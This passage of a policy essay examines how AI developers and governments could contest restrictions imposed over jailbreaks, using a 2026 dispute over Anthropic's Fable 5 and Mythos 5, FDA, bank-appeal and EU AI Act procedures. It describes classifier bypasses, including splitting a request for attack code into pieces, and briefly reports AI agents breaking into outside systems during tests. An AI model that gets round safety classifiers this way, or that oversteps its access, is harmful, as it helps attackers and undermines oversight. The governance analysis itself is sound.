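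Publishing a jailbreak lets other researchers check it and puts pressure on the developer to fix it, but it also shows attackers how to use it. In software security, finders commonly give a company 90 days before they publish. Developers can update a classifier on their own servers faster than that, so 30 days might be enough for most jailbreaks. The developer should be able to ask for more time but not veto publication, because a veto would let it hide embarrassing findings. A government agency could ask for a longer delay if it gave a reason and an end date. If the finder refused, an independent evaluator could decide. Reporting programmes should include these limits in their terms, which may otherwise leave the decision to the developer.

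Delaying publication helps much less with open-weight models, because copies already downloaded never get the fix. In that case, the finder should publish the flaw's severity and the names of the affected models but keep the working prompts private.

### Anthropic's commitments and the Commerce Department's conditions

When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic announced four commitments:

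- **Early access:** For models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, designated government partners can test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
- **Information sharing:** Anthropic will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government and share new safeguards for independent testing. It will also send officials its threat reports before publication and take part in the clearinghouse.
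- **Joint research:** Anthropic will create teams to work on shared priorities and provide computing power for government testing.
- **A common standard:** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers toward a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the company's obligations more broadly in his letter lifting the controls. In the passage that Outlook Business quotes from Reuters, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to inform the government of "any malicious activity", and to work with it on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models.

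The differences between the two versions could lead to another dispute. Anthropic promised to report "significant" jailbreaks and misuse, whereas "any malicious activity" could include every crude request for a phishing email. Lutnick's mention of "releases" might mean that the company will just consult officials about a launch, or that it needs their agreement. In its list, Anthropic promises to notify the government quickly but sets no deadline.

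The promise to share information might not have applied to Amazon's finding, because Anthropic considered it minor. A shared severity scale could make it clearer when developers must share. For example, they could be required to notify officials within 24 hours of any jailbreak at or above an agreed level. The finder's score should also count, because otherwise a low score from the developer would keep the report from officials.

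Neither Anthropic's list nor the quoted passage from Lutnick's letter includes a promise by the government to share its evidence of a bypass, its threat assessment or its threshold. A more balanced agreement would require officials who allege a bypass to supply the prompts and outputs within a day, so the developer could fix the problem or challenge the finding.

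## Procedures for contesting a finding

A developer with the prompts and outputs behind an alleged bypass can test the claim itself, but it also needs someone to hear its objection. In June 2026 Anthropic could argue only with the officials preparing the order and, afterwards, with their departments. In its statement that evening, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A month later the government had still not disclosed how a developer could appeal such an order, according to security vendor Bright Defense's summary of the episode, *Claude Fable 5 Restored After U.S. Lifts Export Controls* (2026).

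### What outsiders asked for in June

On Sunday 14 June, security professionals led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published an open letter to Lutnick and to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. They titled it "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", according to SC Media. They asked the government to replace the order with a transparent technical review. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories that evening, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. Bright Defense reports that the number later reached 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of security and 21 chief executives.

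The signatories argued that other leading models could do what Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Stamos told Axios that officials seemed alarmed by the model's "proofs of concept", which show that someone can exploit a flaw and which defenders also use. He said only the Mythos models could turn these into fully autonomous attacks. He added that nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and tell it to find all the security bugs.

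A neutral tester could have checked much of this within days by using Amazon's technique on the Linux kernel. Most of the signatories had probably not seen Amazon's report, and many worked for companies that wanted the model back. Their letter is therefore a good argument for a review, but weaker evidence of what the review would have found.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June (Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). They asked who had evaluated the models, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic. They also asked whether the company had been able to fix the problem before the order, what would get the order lifted, and who would decide. A good written notice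 on 12 June would have answered most of these questions.

### From notice to decision

The notice should name the model version, the behaviour that worries the government, the standard it thinks the safeguards fail and the change that would satisfy it. In the pump-controller dispute, the ministry might write that users get working attack code by splitting a request into a dozen pieces, and that it will drop its objection once this works in fewer than one attempt in 1,000. If it writes only that the model endangers critical infrastructure, the developer has to guess what to fix. The ministry should also describe the harmful result, because a developer told only about the technique may patch it and leave similar ones working. It should keep the details confidential until there is a fix.

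Each side then discloses its evidence. The *Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations*, issued by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, are a useful model. They require that each side receive whatever the other submits to an appeal panel in time to prepare, within the legal limits on disclosure. The panel must also share in writing any private exchange with the FDIC's supervisory staff about the substance of the case. A panel on AI safeguards could also refuse to rely on classified evidence unless a cleared expert acting for the developer has seen it. The government might sometimes reasonably choose to lose the argument rather than reveal a source.

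Next, the two sides should try to reproduce the failure together, with a neutral expert keeping the record. They have to agree in advance how many attempts to make. If a technique works 3% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that 30 independent attempts will all fail (0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40), and the developer could then honestly report that it found no bypass. With 100 attempts, that chance falls to about 5%. The developer must also keep an unaltered copy of the disputed version, because its engineers will probably start changing the classifier as soon as they hear of the problem.

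The testers should first reproduce the reported outputs, which may take only hours. They should then try the technique on harder targets and give the same tasks to models that anyone can already use. Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report with the government and Amazon, but only in the two weeks after the order.

The developer's written answer should commit it to a position. It may argue that the bypass doesn't work, that it works but gives no uplift, that the standard permits it, or that a new classifier now blocks it. Each argument needs different evidence, and a developer that switches between them can waste days. A named executive should sign the answer, much as US national banks need their board's approval to appeal a supervisor's finding. The risk at this stage is too little time, because a developer that gets the prompts on Friday evening and has to answer by Saturday morning can't run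 a proper comparison.

At the hearing, independent experts question the developer's engineers and the government's testers. The panel could decide faster from documents alone, but experts often find the weak point in a test by questioning the person who ran it. An oral hearing can favour the side with the better speaker. To reduce that advantage, the panel should limit the hearing to a day, work from the joint test record and be able to order another test overnight. Prompts that bypass the safeguards should be discussed in a closed session.

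The panel then has to publish its reasons, including the standard it applied, the figures it relied on and any dissent. Outsiders got very little of this at the end of the Fable 5 dispute. In a post on X quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5", but he didn't name a test the model had passed. Accounts even differ on the new classifier's block rate, which Anthropic gave as "over 99%" and CyberScoop as 99.9%. In 10,000 attempts, a 99% block rate would let 100 through and a 99.9% rate would let 10 through.

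Officials can also suppress a well-reasoned decision. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that someone had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. The statute should therefore require publication by a fixed date, with a narrow exception for attack details and classified facts.

The procedure also needs a rule for when the panel misses its deadline. If the restriction continues, officials who favor it have no reason to hurry, but if it lapses, the developer can gain by handing over its logs slowly. For a model already on the market, a reasonable rule would count delay against the side that caused it. If the panel itself caused the delay, it would get one short extension, after which the restriction would lapse unless a senior official renewed it in writing. A model not yet on the market could stay unreleased during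 the extension, because the developer should bear the burden of proof before release.

### Scientific disputes at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) settles most scientific disputes with companies through appeals within its own hierarchy. If a review division turns down a new drug, the company can appeal to the office above the division and eventually to the director of the FDA's drug centre. One senior official decides at each level. The FDA aims to answer a drug appeal within 30 days. For appeals of significant decisions on medical devices, federal law generally gives the FDA 45 days from the request to decide, or 30 days from a meeting if the company asks for one.

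A drug appeal has to rest on the evidence the division already had. New data go back to the division, so that the senior official reviews the original judgement instead of making a new one. A win rate would understate what companies get from appeals, because an official who rejects one may still explain what further evidence would be enough.

The FDA can also ask a panel of outside scientists for advice, and Congress required it to let companies request such a review of a scientific controversy. The FDA does not have to follow the panel's advice. In November 2020, during an ordinary review rather than a dispute, no member of an advisory committee voted to accept the one successful trial of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, as primary evidence that it worked. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 under a different legal standard, and three committee members resigned.

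The FDA's system would suit a dispute before release, when a model, like an unapproved drug, is not yet in general use. It suits a live jailbreak less well, because the attackers and the classifier can change during 30 days of review. Supervisory review also needs a supervisor who did not take part in the decision. Lutnick signed the June order himself, and the Commerce Department had no one above him to review it.

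### Appeals by banks

Since 1994, US law has required federal bank regulators to let banks appeal a finding within the agency to someone who does not report to the official who made it. A bank might appeal a poor safety rating or an order to fix its accounting for bad loans.

A bank contesting an FDIC finding has 60 days to ask the relevant division head to review it, and the division head has 45 days to answer. The bank then has 30 days to appeal to a three-member panel, which meets within 90 days of the filing and decides within 45 days of meeting. The whole process can take up to 270 days. If Anthropic had filed immediately at each stage on the same timetable, a final decision could have come as late as 9 December, more than five months after Fable 5 returned.

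The FDIC panel doesn't defer to either side, but the bank has the burden of proof. The FDIC regards the usual civil standard, more likely than not, as generally consistent with how it has decided appeals. One commenter objected that the burden of proof would let an appeal succeed only if the examiners were clearly wrong, which seems overstated given that standard. The panel also has to follow the FDIC's existing policies, and the FDIC's lawyers can make it revise a decision that conflicts with those policies.

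Banks rarely appeal their supervisors' decisions and seldom win when they do. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, oversaw 1,040 institutions in 2024 and received 11 appeals. The agency won ten and the other ended in a split decision, according to *Bank Appeals Process* (2026), the OCC's proposal to reform its system. It also won all 12 appeals over referrals for possible lending discrimination between 2017 and 2024. Banks did somewhat better with panels of examiners from several agencies, which upheld the original decision in about 80% of the 30 disputes they heard over large shared loans from 2021 to 2024.

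These figures don't prove bias. Banks and examiners settle many disputes informally, and the ones that remain may be the banks' weaker cases. The sample is also very small. Even if one appeal in five deserved to succeed outright, there would be about a 9% chance that none of these 11 did. The OCC itself worries that banks don't expect a fair hearing or fear damaging their relationship with their regulator. It proposes a three-member board that would consider each case afresh. Orrick's *OCC proposes revisions to process for banks to appeal material supervisory determinations* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the proposal would also strengthen the ban on retaliation and make the ombudsman, who now decides appeals, a neutral liaison who helps banks through them.

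AI developers would probably fear retaliation more than banks do, because a frontier developer may depend on the same government for contracts, export permission and approval of its next model. The OCC's ombudsman asks banks about retaliation 60 days after a decision and again 60 days after their next examination. The proposal would also bar the agency from imposing a substantially similar decision on the same facts after losing an appeal. That rule would help developers, but it would have to allow for new attack techniques.

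Two features of the bank system suit AI safeguards poorly. The FDIC's panel considers only the facts as they stood when examiners made the finding, not later repairs. That makes sense for judging whether the examiners were right, but a developer with a new classifier also needs a decision on the current product. The FDIC also excludes some urgent matters from review, such as the facts behind a planned enforcement action over unsafe banking practices. An order based on national security, like the one in June, would probably fall under a similar exclusion. The bank model fits slower disagreements better, such as whether a developer's false-alarm rate is within an agreed limit.

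### Experts appointed by contract

In expert determination, two companies agree in advance that a named expert will settle a technical question, such as whether a turbine meets its specification. The process can take as little as a few weeks. English courts will generally uphold the result even if the expert made a mistake, unless there was fraud or the expert answered a different question from the one in the contract. Arbitration is closer to a private trial, with legal argument as well as evidence, and a large case often takes more than a year. Most of these proceedings are confidential, so nobody can calculate a reliable success rate for challengers.

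Under British construction law, either party to most building contracts can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally has 28 days to decide. The parties must comply with the decision straight away, but either can still take the whole dispute to court or arbitration afterwards. Long disputes were leaving builders without money to pay their workers, so Parliament accepted that some quick decisions would be wrong.

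Contracts could work well between a developer and an auditor, or between the members of an industry body. They could also cover disputes with a government that buys a model and complains that the classifier blocks its analysts' legitimate work. They are much less useful when the government acts as a regulator. US agencies may agree to binding arbitration, but Congress told them to consider avoiding it when a case raises significant questions of policy, as the dispute over Fable 5 did. A private agreement also gives no say to the water companies that an attacker might target.

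### Who should sit on the panel

A standing panel can start work within hours, and its members already know the severity scale and the main developers' systems. It would also apply a standard more consistently. But whoever appoints the panel influences every case, and both developers and officials know whom to lobby. A panel formed for each case is harder to influence in advance and can include a virologist for one dispute and an expert on industrial controls for another. But the parties may spend the first week arguing about who should be on it.

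A single technical referee is the fastest and cheapest of the three options. One person is probably enough to judge whether a technique works, but not how much danger it adds. If each expert has an 80% chance of being right and they err independently, a majority of three experts is right about 90% of the time. The gain disappears if shared training leads all three to make the same mistakes.

The best arrangement is probably a standing roster with one referee always on call. The referee would supervise the joint tests in the first days, and a panel of three from the roster would hear any remaining disputes. Members would serve one fixed term. The OCC proposes non-renewable terms for its outside appointees so that they don't feel pressure to favour the agency to win reappointment. To keep one official from choosing the whole roster, Congress could divide the appointments between the Commerce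 Department, the national academies and a body representing infrastructure operators.

The roster would have to be larger than one might expect. Suppose it has 24 members, and half of them know enough about hacking to hear a dispute like the one in June. If a quarter of those 12 have recent ties to one of the parties, nine are left. Each side could then reject two, and a lottery would choose three of the remaining five. With a roster of 12, the same process would leave at most one person for the lottery.

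An expert should not sit on a panel if they own shares in the developer, work for one of its rivals, or belong to a laboratory that depends on contracts with the agency that made the finding. But strict conflict rules reduce the number of eligible experts. Partly for this reason, the FDIC refused to make its former examiners wait three years before joining its panels, and instead publishes panel members' backgrounds. The first three reviewing officials it announced had all worked for the agency, though two had also been bank executives. They may be fair, but a bank that distrusts the FDIC could reasonably want someone from outside. An AI roster limited to former employees of the Commerce Department's testing centre and the large developers would have the same problem.

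Some members also need security clearances before a dispute begins, because getting one can take months. The government grants clearances and can withdraw them, so it could use them to influence who sits on a panel. Two safeguards are to clear many more members than a single case needs and to choose a replacement by lottery when a member loses a clearance or steps aside over a conflict of interest. The OCC's proposal is weaker here because, if one member steps aside and the other two disagree, the head of the agency would decide whether the agency was right.

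A panel also needs protection from the agency that hosts it. The FDIC created an independent appeals office in January 2021 and abolished it in May 2022, before it had considered any cases. In January 2026 the FDIC decided to bring it back. Establishing a panel by statute would make such reversals harder.

### Advice or a binding decision

An advisory decision is easy to introduce because no official loses any power. It can still influence the government if the government has to publish it, since ignoring a unanimous panel is embarrassing. But the Aduhelm case shows that an agency may accept the embarrassment. A developer would gain little from winning if its model stayed offline.

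A binding decision gives both sides a reason to take the hearing seriously. It also lets three experts overrule officials who answer to voters, on a question that may involve many lives. In the United States, a panel whose decisions a cabinet secretary could not overturn would probably face a constitutional objection as well. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges could not issue final decisions for the government unless a senior official appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate could review them.

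It makes more sense to separate the facts from the decision to restrict. The panel would determine whether the technique works, what it unlocks and whether the repair stops it. Each finding would stand unless the secretary personally rejected it in writing and cited evidence. The secretary would still decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable under the published standard. This would leave the government with more power than Anthropic would like, but officials could no longer justify a restriction with a technical claim that the joint tests had contradicted. Without a published standard, the secretary could accept every finding and still restrict the model for any reason.

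### Fable 5 on an invented timetable

The timetable below is hypothetical. It assumes that Congress had set up this procedure and its roster before June and allowed seven days for a decision. To isolate the effect of the procedure, it also assumes that officials still shut down both models on 12 June.

| Day | Invented procedure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Friday 12 June | Commerce sends Anthropic a written notice with Amazon's prompts and outputs, the standard and the conditions for lifting the order | The order arrives, without specific details according to Anthropic |
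| 1: Saturday 13 June | The referee secures a copy of Fable 5 and has Anthropic search its logs for the technique; the NSA shows its results to cleared experts | Sacks gives the government's account on X |
| 2–3: Sunday and Monday | Both sides test the technique on Amazon's examples, on 20 harder targets and on weaker models | Security experts publish their letter; Anthropic's staff meet Commerce officials |
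| 4: Tuesday 16 June | Anthropic answers in writing | The talks end in an impasse |
| 5–6: Wednesday and Thursday | A panel of three holds a one-day hearing and orders any missing tests | House members send their questions; an Anthropic executive predicts a return within days |
| 7: Friday 19 June | The panel publishes its findings, and Lutnick keeps or lifts the order with reasons | Fable 5 is still offline and returns on 1 July |

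The log search on day 1 would have been unusually informative because the records should have covered the whole period since Fable 5's release. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for the model, which had been out for only three days. If the records had shown several accounts using the technique against real companies, the case for the shutdown would have been much stronger before anyone argued about uplift.

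The tests on days 2 and 3 would have mattered most. If they had confirmed Anthropic's comparison with weaker models and the technique had failed on all 20 harder targets, the panel would have found almost no uplift. Lutnick would then have had to lift the order on Fable 5 or explain why he rejected the result. The model could have returned around 20 June, 11 days earlier than it did. It might also have returned with its original classifier, sparing programmers the extra false alarms.

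If the technique had instead produced working attacks on, for example, eight of the 20 targets, Fable 5 would have stayed offline while Anthropic fixed a much larger problem than the one in Amazon's report, and the shutdown could have lasted longer than 18 days. The procedure would still have helped, because engineers would have known what the repair had to stop and customers would have known why they were waiting. The public evidence makes the first result more likely, but the NSA's undisclosed review is a good reason not to be confident.

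A dated, written notice would also have settled some of the argument about who refused what, because it would have shown what officials asked for and when. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily within 24 hours and that Amodei took about 75 minutes to come to the phone. Anthropic's side describes a 90-minute deadline.

The procedure would not have prevented the first week of the shutdown. It also would not have helped much if officials had insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic already accepted that some bypasses existed, so the panel could only have confirmed that Fable 5 did not meet that requirement.

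Mythos 5 would probably have stayed restricted in either case because of suspected Chinese access, which the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* also reported. Tests of Fable 5's classifier can't show who had used Mythos 5. The government would have needed to send a second notice about access, and a different panel would have had to examine account records and intelligence reports.

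## The European Union's statutory procedure

The European Union has already put much of such a procedure into law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. *Article 88*, as reproduced by Springlex, gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, exclusive power to enforce these duties, which it does through its AI Office.

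The Commission has had its enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, according to its notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives a later date, August 2027, for models already on the market before August 2025. Fable 5 came out too recently to benefit from that delay. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments this year postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission's official text of *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, which contain its main powers over general-purpose models, shows no amendments as of 27 July 2026.

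### From an alert to a withdrawal

A case can begin with the scientific panel. The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts, most of them academics, for renewable two-year terms. Under *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires a majority of the members, so an alert takes 31 votes. The panel must give facts and reasons for the alert, but the Commission doesn't have to act on it.

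The Commission can then request documents and information under Article 91. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and eventually fine it, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

Article 92 lets the AI Office, or independent experts it appoints, test the model if the documents don't show whether the developer is complying or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, a set of procedural rules from July, the Commission can demand as much access as the developer's employees have, including source code and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It can also make the developer turn off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. The US executive order of June 2026 gives American evaluators no comparable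 right.

When it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with developers over at least the previous 12 months, but such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. The developer can object to an expert, but the objection leads to removal only if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails the legal criteria.

The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly to test a model. A member who voted for an alert could therefore test the model concerned, and would have a reason to find the alert justified. Members who voted against the alert might be biased the other way, so after an alert it would be better to choose testers from outside the panel. The AI Office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is also listed as a panel member, which further weakens the separation between the panel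 that raises alerts and the office that investigates them.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article explicitly requires an evaluation only for the first request, even though it is the milder one. A withdrawal only has to be "necessary and appropriate", although the courts would probably expect strong evidence for such a drastic step. A developer that ignores either request risks a fine.

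The developer can avoid an order by offering to fix the problem. If the Commission accepts, it can make the promise binding and close the matter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies offer remedies and the Commission makes no formal finding against them. This is probably the best way to handle a jailbreak, because both sides usually want it fixed quickly.

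### Hearings, fines and the Court

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that EU law already gives sellers of other regulated products. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the developer at least ten working days to respond. In an emergency it can act first and hear the developer afterwards.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but Article 101 applies the 3% maximum to those offences too.

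Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and can ask to see the Commission's file. Outside lawyers and technical experts working for the developer can normally read the documents unredacted, as long as they don't pass confidential material to their client. This handles secret evidence well, but these advisers can't see the Commission's internal documents or confidential material from national authorities, so an intelligence agency's assessment could stay hidden from them.

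The rules guarantee this access only in proceedings for a fine. A developer facing a withdrawal would have to rely on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which includes a general right to see one's own file. A withdrawal could easily cost a developer more than a fine, so the rules should guarantee the same access in both cases.

Judges also have more power over fines than over withdrawals. They can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They can annul a withdrawal if the Commission broke the law or got the facts wrong, but they can't replace it with a milder measure, and they usually give the Commission some leeway on complex technical questions. Developers would normally sue in the General Court and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

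The procedural rules also let the Commission impose interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when it has found an apparent infringement and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. The rules set no time limit on these measures. Articles 92, 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, so a developer could argue that the Commission gave itself a power that legislators had not granted. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model.

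### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act sets no limit on how often an attack may succeed before safeguards count as inadequate. A voluntary Code of Practice fills part of this gap. Under its safety chapter, published in July 2025, a developer defines in advance how much risk it will accept, includes a safety margin, and releases a model only if the risk stays within that limit. The developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. Its safeguards also have to withstand deliberate attacks such as jailbreaks.

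The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. After release, the developer must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including to versions with the fewest safeguards.

The Code is more demanding than a promise to follow a safety framework, because the developer has to justify its decision to a regulator. But the developer still chooses the evaluators and proposes the risk limit, so two companies could accept different levels of risk for equally capable models and both follow the Code. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also objects that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check them.

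Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's company signed only the safety chapter, and Meta didn't sign at all. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show compliance another way. Christoph reports that they can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. The Commission can still fine a developer that has signed, but it must take the developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

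### The pump-controller dispute in Europe

In this hypothetical case, the scientific panel learns that the technique from the pump-controller example works on a model on sale in the EU. The Commission could skip some of the stages below.

| Stage | What happens | Can the developer answer? | Does an outsider test the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 35 panel members vote to alert the AI Office | No guaranteed right | Not required, though members may have tried the technique |
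| Request for information | The Office asks for misuse logs and earlier test results | Yes, in writing | No new test, but the Office can request outside evaluators' reports |
| Structured dialogue | The developer says a new classifier will take three weeks | Yes, and it can offer commitments | No |
| Evaluation | Two appointed experts get working code in 3% of attempts | It can object to the experts | Yes |
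| Request for measures | The Commission proposes restricting the model until the repair works | Yes, normally with at least ten working days | Not required |
| Preliminary findings | The Commission says the developer neglected the risk | Yes, with at least 21 days and access to the file | No, but the developer's outside experts can check the evidence |
| Decision | The Commission fines the developer €200 million | No further right before the decision | No |
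| Court | Judges reduce the fine to €120 million | Yes, in writing and usually at a hearing | Only if the judges appoint an expert, which they seldom do |

Outside experts test the safeguards before the developer repairs them, and no rule requires the experts to retest afterwards. The Commission could fix this by writing a retest into a binding commitment. For example, the commitment could require that 3,000 varied attacks by the same experts on the new classifier produce no working code.

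Most of the stages also have no deadline. The developer's minimum response periods total only about five weeks, but the Commission can take as long as it likes over the evaluation and the decision. The court stage could take years. In 2009 the Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion for a competition offence, and the General Court annulled the fine in 2022. A ruling that slow can correct an injustice to a company, but it comes too late to help decide whether a model should be online next week.

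The procedure is also of little use to someone who thinks a safeguard is too strict. Companies that build products on a model can complain that its developer has broken the Act, but a classifier that blocks too many engineers probably doesn't break it.

### The Commission as investigator and judge

The EU separates the four jobs in a dispute over safeguards better than the United States did in June. Legislators wrote the basic duties, developers and outside evaluators do much of the testing, a panel of scientists can warn of risks, and independent judges can review the result. But the Commission chooses the official testers, interprets their findings, and imposes any penalty.

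EU competition law has combined these jobs in the same way for decades, and the Intel case suggests that court review is a real check on it. This works less well for AI because a developer may need an answer within days. A hearing officer from outside the AI Office who could order a neutral retest before a withdrawal would reduce the problem without a new agency.

The Commission also runs the EU's trade policy. After it announced an €890 million fine on Google under another digital law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports. Officials could face pressure to treat an American developer leniently to avoid tariffs, or harshly to look tough in a trade dispute.

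### The first four months

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Some went to developers of the most advanced models and asked about security, the access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use. Euractiv reports that the Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. In September, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

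The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems during tests in the summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). The Commission may open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission's spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" so far and was assessing the replies.

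These cases may not reveal much about how the EU would handle a jailbreak. The Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers accidents during testing. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks. A jailbreak of a model already on sale wouldn't raise the question of whether the Act covers testing.

The Commission prefers to start with informal talks. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical dialogues with developers "a first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where the dialogues fall short. This is sensible when a developer cooperates, but outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office has dropped a valid concern in private.

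The AI Office also doesn't have the staff for many formal cases. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 employees in July, with 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees in the 2027 budget. If the safety team only examined the roughly five frontier developers, each developer would get seven or eight people. That could be enough for one thorough evaluation, since METR needed the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff for its autumn assessment of Anthropic. But the team would be strained if several developers released new models in the same month, and the same staff may also have to advise on fines and answer developers' objections. Outside experts would help, though Christoph notes that few people are qualified.

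### When another government controls access

The Commission can require a developer to let it test a model, but it can't bind the developer's home government. In June 2026 the US order cut Europeans off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours. If Washington issued a similar order during an EU evaluation, the developer would have to choose between a European fine for refusing access and American criminal penalties for granting it. The Commission can fine a developer only for intentional or negligent conduct, so the developer could argue that it had no real choice. It is unclear from Article 101 whether that argument would succeed.

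An informal American request, like the one that delayed UK AISI's testing in September, would be a much weaker excuse because the developer could legally refuse it. But a developer that needs US government contracts and export permission might still comply with the request, since the EU could fine it at most 3% of its turnover and angering the US government could cost it much more.

The Commission could respond by banning the model from the EU market. A ban would be a serious threat to a developer with many European customers, but it would achieve nothing if the United States had already cut those customers off. It would also take the model away from European hospitals and utilities that use it to repair their systems.

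Testing early would help because results from before an American order would remain useful afterwards, though they would provide little evidence about a later repair. Cornelißen reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September. The Commission could also demand a copy of the weights to run on European computers, but the developer would fear theft and the US government could treat the transfer as an export. A more practical solution would be an agreement that future US export orders exempt a small group of named European testers, who would work on the developer's servers.

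## Emergency orders and court review

Attackers can use a jailbreak while a hearing is under way, even if it takes only a week, so a government may need to restrict a model before anyone has decided who is right about its safeguards. The case for acting early is strongest when the damage would be hard to reverse and attackers are likely to strike before the decision. Both are probably true if a working prompt for attacking pump controllers is circulating on a public forum. If one researcher found the prompt and reported it privately, waiting a few days is much safer.

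### A ladder of interim measures

The mildest interim measure is a notice, in which officials tell the developer their concerns without restricting the model. They can also demand an urgent fix, such as a crude filter within 48 hours, or order the developer to block one function, such as writing code that communicates with industrial controllers. Blocking a function stops honest engineers too, but everyone else can keep using the model. Limiting access to verified users lets those engineers continue, though the developer has to check who they are. The last resort is to suspend the whole model.

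The June order limited only who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic had to suspend both models for everyone to comply. Before ordering a partial restriction, officials should therefore ask whether the developer can carry it out.

On 26 June, the government moved to allowing access for verified users. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes a second letter that exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Verification also has drawbacks. Anthropic changed its privacy policy so it could collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer, another law firm. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, raises the questions of who sets such tiers of access, on what published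 criteria, and what people who are denied access can do about it.

### When suspension beats waiting

Suppose the dispute over the pump-controller technique will take seven days to decide. Officials think there is a 30% chance that the technique is as dangerous as the ministry fears. If it is, and nobody restricts the model, there is a 10% chance that someone uses the technique that week in an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage from waiting is 0.3 × 0.1 × $10 billion, or $300 million. A suspension prevents the attack but costs users $30 million a day, or $210 million over the week. With these invented numbers, suspension is better than waiting, and it would be at any chance above 21% that the ministry is right.

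Milder measures do even better. In the table, blocking one function costs $5 million a day and prevents 80% of the expected damage, while limiting access to verified users costs $15 million a day and prevents 90%. The table leaves out an urgent fix because its value depends on how soon it is ready.

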